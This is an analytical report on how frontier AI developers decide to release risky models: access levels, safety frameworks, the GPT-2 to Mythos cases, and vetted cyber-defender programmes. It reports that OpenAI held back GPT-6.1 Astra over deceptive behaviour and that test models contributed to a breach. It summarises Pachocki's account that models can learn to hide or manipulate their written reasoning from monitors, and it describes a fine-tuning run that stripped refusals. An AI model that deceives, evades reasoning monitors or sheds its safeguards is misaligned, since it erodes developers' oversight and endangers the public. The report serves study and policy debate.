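# Releasing AI models whose risks are poorly understood: what developers have decided and said, and who should decide

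## What a release decision is and why no settled practice governs it

An AI model is a computer program that learns its abilities from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A company releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it in some form. Usually, the company tests a new model, publishes a system card (a document reporting the model's tests, risks and safeguards) and sells access over the internet.

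In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google departed from that routine for several frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Each company restricted or held back models because it judged the risks too high for an ordinary launch. They had no agreed practice to follow instead.

### From internal use to open weights

A developer usually has more options than releasing a model or withholding it. The options differ in who can use the model, how much of that use the developer can see, and whether the developer can reverse its decision.

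A company's employees are the first to use a new model, working with it on the company's own code and research, often before any customer hears of it. The company can log what the model does and shut it down at will, but outsiders see almost nothing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature and found that far less is public about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on outside release, even though the most advanced systems are often used internally first. Internal use can also cause harm outside the company that shutting down the model cannot undo. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing played a part in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

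Under vetted access, the developer or a government checks organisations and admits only those it approves. Google chose this for Gemini 4 Argon, which its chief AI architect presented as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google's Fairwind programme vets organisations, limits access to approved teams within them and forbids them to resell or share it. The developer knows who its users are and can end their access by closing their accounts. The risk is that users may leak their access or pass on what the model finds.

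General release opens the model to any customer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can run classifiers (separate programs that read requests or answers and block or reroute those they judge dangerous), suspend accounts, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. But it no longer knows much about who is using the model, and an attacker who has already obtained working attack code keeps it even if the developer withdraws the model. A general release can also still exclude some customers. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to some cybersecurity customers first and planned to add other paying customers later, but left out people on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan, Gulf News reported. This kind of release in steps, with a new decision before each one, is called staged release.

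In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. It then cannot see who runs the model or for what purpose, and it cannot recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can cheaply retrain such a model on new data to change its behaviour and bypass its safeguards, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken those safeguards by accident. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Open-weight release also has benefits, since scientists and small firms can study and adapt the model without asking permission. A developer that begins with a few users can add more later, but it cannot regain control of a model once the weights are published.

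### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm done by people who use a model for bad ends, such as criminals who have it write an attack on a hospital's network. Misalignment means that a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user, which can happen even if nobody means harm. Google prepared for both in Argon, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. It designed the model to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and built systems that monitor the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is going beyond the user's instructions.

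The same release choice can affect these two risks differently. Vetted access keeps out most of the people who would misuse a model, but it doesn't change how the model behaves. A trustworthy security team that connects a misaligned model to its network faces the same danger as any other customer, and perhaps a greater one, because defenders have reason to give the model deep access to important systems. Restricting a model to internal use nearly eliminates misuse by outsiders unless someone steals the weights, but the models in the Hugging Face breach were in internal use. General release adds both potential abusers and places where a misaligned model can do damage, though it also reveals faults that the developer's tests missed. Once the weights are public, the developer can't block criminals from using the model or fix faults in copies that people have already downloaded.

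A company worried about misuse therefore has to consider mainly who will use the model, while one worried about misalignment has to consider what the model can access, including inside the company. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company wants development to be safe in both internal and external settings but applies "an extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A stricter standard for release than for internal use makes sense for misuse, but the case for it is weaker for misalignment, since a model inside the company may work on the company's own code and on the training of its successors.

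### What a safety framework contains

Companies do have written policies for these decisions, called safety frameworks. A company's framework states which abilities call for which protections before it trains, uses or releases a model. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had published theirs, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe measures against theft of the weights. Only nine set ability thresholds, and a slightly different group of nine state conditions under which they would halt a release.

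A typical framework centres on a conditional rule, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, breaks into two steps. The company tests whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards. If it does, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Testers can check, at least roughly, how much a model helps a novice, but deciding whether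 the remaining risk is low enough is a matter of judgement.

Companies also measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Meta considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which comes close to a test of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline can put a careful company at a disadvantage while its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and that a baseline that shifts as new models come out can lead to "risk creep", in which each release looks only slightly worse than what is already on the market but the total risk keeps rising.

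Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta's thresholds stop a release or further development, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's trigger progressively stricter protections. Developers often leave no safety margin in case tests underestimate a model or safeguards fail. They also tend to judge each risk separately, without explaining how several moderate risks should count together.

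Anthropic's 2025 framework assigned approval of relevant training and release decisions to a Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Both checks take place within the company that developed the model.

### How far the frameworks bind

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to. The researchers, from the group SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each company on every criterion, from 0% if its framework did not mention the matter to 100% for exemplary treatment. Two researchers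 assigned the initial scores, and two more reviewed all 780 for consistency.

The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company had reached on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%. A typical company could therefore triple its score by adopting what its competitors have already written down, so immature science cannot fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median and the combined framework was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined framework scored 75%. In risk analysis, the combined framework scored only 39%, which suggests that the industry has fewer good practices to copy in that area.

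Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on having a protocol for deciding whether to proceed, so most have at least described how they reach a release decision. Far fewer have described checks on the people who make it. Eight companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer, seven scored zero on internal audit, and none committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Within risk treatment, they scored lowest on assurance against loss of control, the extreme form of misalignment, with a median of 6%. These documents contain thresholds for models that would be dangerous in an attacker's hands, but they contain much less about models that misbehave on their own, which was OpenAI's difficulty with GPT-6.1 Astra.

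The ranking deserves little weight. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company can score well while breaking detailed promises, or badly despite good habits if its framework is terse. They checked whether each commitment was present without judging its quality, and they deliberately chose a demanding benchmark. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates a new version from February 2026. Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point in this study, but other raters, who consider more than the frameworks, place Google DeepMind well above Meta. The gaps that recur in nearly all twelve documents deserve more weight than the ranking, because they do not depend on differences of a few points.

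Guidance is no firmer for publishing a model's weights, the one step that nobody can reverse. Özcan and colleagues looked at the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums in July 2025 and found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may publish the weights of an advanced model. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent model after minimal evaluation. Meta had recently released the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own framework.

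### What a settled norm would supply

No settled norm sets the terms of release for all developers. Each company largely decides for itself how to test for a dangerous ability, what result rules out a given kind of release, who makes the decision, and whether to report its results and any later incidents. California's law and the European Union's code of practice both call for frameworks but leave developers to define the thresholds in them.

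The US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Similarly, the maker of a new medicine must satisfy a regulator with trial results before selling it, and must report serious side effects afterwards. These examples apply only partly to frontier models. Engineers in older industries can often calculate risk from past failures of a product with a defined use, while a frontier model has countless uses, a short history and some users who will try to use it to cause harm.

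Developers have decided each case separately. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages. Seven years later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Even basic facts about a decision can be unclear to outsiders. The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* described the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as delayed, while Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* described it as cancelled.

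| Date | Developer | Model | What the developer decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | Published a small version first and the full weights in November 2019 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted access for selected organisations |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | General release for Fable 5, narrower access for Mythos 5 |
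| June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Restricted access at first |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back: a delay according to The Siasat Daily, a cancellation according to Engadget |
| 30 September 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted access for cybersecurity partners, with a wider release to follow at no fixed date |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | New advanced models | Paused general release |

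## What developers have said about not knowing what to do

Developers have had to choose how to release models without a settled norm, and some have publicly admitted they were unsure of their choice. The clearest admissions come from OpenAI and Anthropic. They were unsure about different things: what a model can do, whether its safeguards will hold, whether the tests mean anything, and who has the right to decide.

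### GPT-2, 2019

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a weak model by the standards of 2026. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced it on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 could continue any text a user gave it, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. On familiar topics such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI still feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse.

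OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model with a technical paper, and withheld the large model's weights, training data and training code. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It was unsure partly because it could list possible abuses but could not say how likely they were. It also knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, so withholding it could only delay its spread. OpenAI wanted AI researchers to use the delay to work out publication norms, as biologists and security researchers had long tried to do for findings that criminals could use. It asked governments to track the technology's spread and effects, and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

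The smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million parameters. In May 2019 OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security. (It originally reported the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million.) The company thought the 355-million version was easier to misuse than the smallest one, but judged that many groups could already train something similar. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish their own versions, and how much demand there was for good uses. It said it was still uncertain about some of these factors.

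A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had published a full-size model. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of the readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Programs for detecting machine-written text were right more than 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. The company said the findings on credibility made it more cautious in general. It still planned to release the largest version within a few months, unless a partner's research or misuse of the 774-million version changed its mind.

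OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019. In a survey, people had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so it seemed only slightly more convincing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and had tried it with four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases.

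That finding is limited, partly because some misuse could have gone unnoticed. In tests, OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too inaccurate to rely on alone. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. In addition, the public had had access only to the smaller versions until then.

Other developers had released larger models since August, which removed much of the reason for waiting. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The norms it had asked for were slow to develop, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that staged releases still had no standard time frame. It also described how a staged release can fail, as when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the model became available only through its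 developer's servers.

### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic's doubt in May 2025 was narrower, and concerned whether Claude Opus 4 had reached one threshold in the company's policy at the time. The threshold was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy required a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having decided whether it had reached the threshold.

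Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for these protections for Claude Opus 4. The model had clearly outperformed an earlier one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for weapons work. Some outside testers had also reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic explained that testing for dangerous abilities is inherently difficult, and that reaching a verdict takes longer the closer a model is to the threshold.

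The company put the model on general release before establishing whether it needed extra precautions, and added them anyway. It used classifiers to block a narrow class of information, at first only about biological weapons. It paid outside researchers who reported jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards), and it protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. If the precautions proved unnecessary, they would have used some extra computing and blocked some legitimate requests by mistake, which is a small harm compared with the one the company was trying to prevent.

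Anthropic wasn't sure of the protections either. It expected the first version of them to be imperfect, and its testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might work. Anthropic said in its announcement that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them, and that the wider question of which measures to apply to frontier models was "far from solved".

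OpenAI could not use the same approach two months later, because it was about to publish the weights of a new model. On 11 July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch planned for the following week, as Gizmodo (2025) reported. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and was "not yet sure how long it will take us". He and Aidan Clark, a research head at the company, both stressed that publishing the weights could not be undone. Clark wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

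People online suggested other reasons for the delay: that OpenAI had found a serious flaw just before the launch, or that it feared comparison with Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on the day of Altman's post. Gizmodo found no confirmation that Kimi K2 played a part in the delay. OpenAI released its model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August (Fortune, 2025), about three weeks later than planned.

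*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) described how OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss model. Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which is little evidence of how a model behaves after an attacker has altered it. The researchers therefore acted as an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser, and on hacking challenges.

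Overall, the altered model scored below OpenAI o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" level in both biology and cybersecurity. Among open-weight models it was generally the most capable in biology, though by small margins. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the rival models in the same way, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them.

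OpenAI had been unsure of something it could measure, and the results of measuring it contributed to the company's decision to release. The study could not determine how much added risk is acceptable, and Wallace and colleagues left that question to OpenAI's wider decision process.

### Doubts about the tests and the rules in 2026

By April 2026 Anthropic had doubts about the tests themselves. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected organisations for cyber defence, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic described the release process as "novel in a number of ways". It had never before published a system card for a model without making the model generally available, and it was applying a new version of its safety framework for the first time. Anthropic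 states in a footnote that the framework, which it had written for such decisions, did not require the restriction, its most cautious release decision up to then.

Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low, but said its evidence had become uncertain. The model scored at or near the maximum on many of the most concrete tests, so those tests could no longer measure how much more it could do. The company relied instead on performance trends, which it called highly noisy and backward-looking, and on staff reports, which it called inherently subjective. Late in the process, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and rely too much on monitoring its written reasoning. "We are not confident that we have identified all issues along these lines", it wrote. Anthropic judged that the model was not yet speeding up AI research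 dramatically, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

Because it was concerned about the model's likely abilities, Anthropic for the first time set aside 24 hours to test an early version for misalignment before giving staff wide access on 24 February. In June it released its next model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, without the relevant safeguards.

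Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders were writing less about particular models and more about the whole field. In June, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier model development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September, gave the fullest account of what OpenAI does not know. Pachocki wrote that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as models improve. A model can surpass people at some tasks and not at others, so it is "increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable it is". No one has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. OpenAI therefore depends on observing its models,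 chiefly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, but its evaluations indicated that it could rely on this method less and less.

Pachocki gave several reasons why models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, and that supervision can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. Pachocki concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing stronger models at full speed for much longer, and proposed turning voluntary frameworks into widely mandated safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

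OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security, and on 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions fit a promise in the essay to withhold further scaling unilaterally when needed, but neither the essay nor the order of events proves that the doubts Pachocki described caused them.

Other statements from that autumn expressed caution but little doubt. Google set no date for a wider release of Gemini 4 Argon, which implies that it did not know when the model would be ready. At OpenAI, Saachi Jain described an "extremely high bar", but the phrase doesn't show whether the company was sure where to set it.

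Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were more direct on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI increasingly makes "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They gave the September pause as an example and said it had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They also wrote that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer".

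### What was unknown, and whether it mattered

The table sorts the statements by what the company said it did not know.

| Statement | What the model can do, or others can do with it | Whether safeguards hold | Whether tests mean anything | Who should decide, and by what rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Main doubt | Some doubt, about detecting its text | – | Some doubt, about publication norms |
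| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Main doubt | Some doubt | Some doubt | – |
| Altman on the open-weight model, July 2025 | Main doubt | – | – | – |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Some doubt | Some doubt | Main doubt | Some doubt |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Some doubt | Main doubt, about alignment and monitoring | Some doubt | Some doubt |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | – | Some doubt, about monitoring | – | Main doubt |

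Doubts about what a model can do appear in most of the record. Doubts about the tests, and about who should set the rules, became much more prominent in 2026. Six statements from two companies cannot establish an industry trend, and differences in their length also affect the comparison, since a system card of more than 240 pages has room for many more admissions than a post of a few lines.

Anthropic's two documents allow a fairer comparison because both are formal reports on a new model. In 2025 the company expected further testing to show whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. In 2026 it was running out of tests that were hard enough to be informative. The change seems real, at least for Anthropic, and what Pachocki wrote about monitoring suggests a similar change at OpenAI.

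Admissions of the first kind usually changed what a company did. OpenAI spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months, Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4, and OpenAI spent about three more weeks on gpt-oss. In each case the company could respond to its ignorance by waiting for evidence, running another study or adding a protection in case the danger was real. The companies still released each model, and the doubt affected only the timing or conditions of the release.

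A company that doubts its tests can't resolve that doubt by running more of them. Anthropic had such doubts about Mythos Preview, but it restricted the model mainly because it had found the model to be skilled at hacking. Nothing in the system card indicates that the doubts alone would have kept the model from general release. Anthropic even judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low under a general release.

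Developers' doubts about who should decide have changed least. In 2019 OpenAI asked AI researchers to settle publication norms, and in 2026 it asked society to settle the limits of AI. Both times it kept making its own decisions in the meantime, and it had little choice while no one else had the job. In November 2026 it took one small step towards a common standard by publishing years of commercially sensitive data on its models' progress.

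### Whether such statements commit anyone to anything

A critic can object that most of these statements are too vague to hold a company to. Anthropic's admission that it may have missed some problems would be true of almost any model, whatever the company did next, and no outsider could show that Anthropic had gone back on it.

Some of the proposals that accompany these admissions also lack important details. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They would not go past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". Reuters pointed out that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits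 Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman called OpenAI's statement of 30 November "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

An admission of doubt can make an earlier promise harder to enforce. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of changing a commitment before releasing Opus 4. One reader agreed that the commitment had changed but asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the original, since it had never determined that Opus 4 needed the stricter protections. A company that has "not yet determined" whether a model needs such protections can leave the question open indefinitely.

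The objection is much weaker where a company tied its doubt to a date, a document or a required action. In February 2019, OpenAI promised to discuss its GPT-2 strategy again in six months. It did so in August, when it also named the findings that might stop the final release. Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger protections if the company failed to show that a model was safely below the threshold. A later Anthropic framework requires the company to publish a discussion of risk when it releases a significantly more capable model, and *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* charges it with failing to do this on time. Whether or not the charge is correct, it was possible only because the framework named a document and said when it was due.

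Even a vague admission can give outsiders useful evidence. Without Anthropic's footnote, readers might have assumed that its framework had kept Mythos Preview off the market, and taken this as proof that such frameworks work. Some imprecision is also honest, because if a model gets top marks on the available tests, a precise estimate of its abilities would mislead people more than an admission that the company doesn't know how capable it is.

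The objection therefore applies best to the statements of 2026, and a change in Anthropic's policy strengthens it. The version that took effect that February still requires the company to say whether a model has crossed its thresholds, but it puts less emphasis on ruling each danger in or out and more on judging overall risk. Anthropic now has to explain its reasoning more fully than it did for Opus 4, but its doubts are less likely to trigger a particular protection automatically.

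## The case for giving a model to vetted defenders first

A developer that doubts its safeguards can still let selected people use a model. In cybersecurity, the argument for selecting defenders starts from the fact that attackers can exploit a software flaw faster than defenders can repair it. An attacker needs only one flaw and can strike on the day of finding it. A defender has to confirm the flaw, write a repair, test it and install it on every machine that runs the program, and each machine stays exposed until then. Attackers therefore start with an advantage if a company gives everyone a strong flaw-finding model on the same day. Giving defenders the model first lets them repair many of the flaws before attackers can look for them with an equally good tool.

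The argument assumes that rival developers will soon build similar models, so no company can keep the ability from attackers permanently. It also assumes that once users install a repair, an attacker with a better model can't bring the flaw back, so a lead of a few months could make software permanently safer. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, expect defenders to gain most in the long run. They compare such models to fuzzers, programs that feed software masses of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers at first, as some people had feared, but open-source projects now rely on them to catch flaws. The researchers add that attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies release these models carelessly.

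Security researchers already follow a similar practice, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer and keeps the details secret while the maintainer fixes it. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch (a repair users can install) if the maintainer finishes early. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium* likened staged access to this practice because both give software makers time before wider exposure.

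Giving a model to vetted defenders first is only partly like coordinated disclosure. An ordinary disclosure reports one flaw directly to the people who can fix it, whereas a model can find flaws in almost any program, and most of the people who maintain those programs won't be among the vetted users. Coordinated disclosure also has a deadline, which puts pressure on slow maintainers and lets everyone know when the secrecy will end. A company that restricts a model decides for itself whether to set an end date and when it should be.

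### What tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed

Anthropic acted on this argument in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. They tested the model on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had produced a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack) from these flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

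In another test, the researchers ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets, all fully patched. It also found flaws that people had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

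Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and by morning they had a complete working exploit. This may matter more to a release decision than the test scores, because it means an attacker would need little skill.

In its own tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute found in April that Mythos Preview was stronger than earlier models but could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. A month later, a newer version completed both of the institute's simulated attacks, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at one and in three of ten at the other, which no model had completed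 before.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that Anthropic had extrapolated its "thousands" of severe flaws from 198 reports that people had checked. Anthropic's researchers had also conceded that one of their best-known examples, a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, would be hard to exploit. Both points make the number of dangerous flaws less certain, but they do little to weaken the Firefox result or the institute's tests, which counted successful attacks.

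### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to defenders through a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

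Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners agreed to use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days and did so on 22 May, halfway through that period. OpenAI made a similar choice on 30 April, when it restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026).

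On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The successor model, Mythos 5, followed the same month. A US export order soon led Anthropic to suspend it temporarily for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

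In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 inside existing security tools. The tools give users a list of flaws and suggested patches, and a person must approve each patch. The model rejects requests to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. This lets more defenders benefit without Anthropic having to trust each of them with the model's full abilities.

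On 6 October the company moved Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, open to any security team that applies and qualifies. By November the newest version, Mythos 5.2, was available through this programme and a separate one for life scientists. Other customers could use its safeguarded counterpart, Claude Fable 5.2.

### How vetted access works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access, which differ mainly in how close the permitted work comes to a real attack.

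| Tier | Who can apply | Main work allowed | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks, developing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

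An organisation applies through an online portal, where an administrator gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its work. An individual shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access also requires evidence of experience. A testing firm can provide an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

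Applicants must also secure their own systems. On the lowest tier, users need more than a password to log in, and at least once every seven days the organisation must replace the digital keys that connect its software to the model. The two higher tiers add background checks and require staff to work on devices that the organisation controls. Applicants attest to these measures themselves, so the programme relies partly on their honesty.

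Approval lifts only some limits. Anthropic relaxes its cybersecurity safeguards according to an organisation's tier but keeps those for other fields, such as biology. It forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data on every tier. An approved organisation can use the model only on its own code and systems unless it gets separate approval for each service it sells. The organisation's customers may not give the model instructions or see its raw output.

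Anthropic keeps prompts to Mythos models and their answers for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Automated systems flag suspicious use, and by default people can review the flags. Some organisations are exempt and can use the model internally without any such record, which presumably makes it harder for Anthropic to reconstruct misuse it discovers late. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Rejected applicants can keep using the public models and apply again after seven days.

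Google's Fairwind programme, announced on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), is similar. Google investigates applicants' security history and record of ethical conduct. It also requires them to track which employees use the model and how (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*), so customers do part of the monitoring.

### What defenders found and what they repaired

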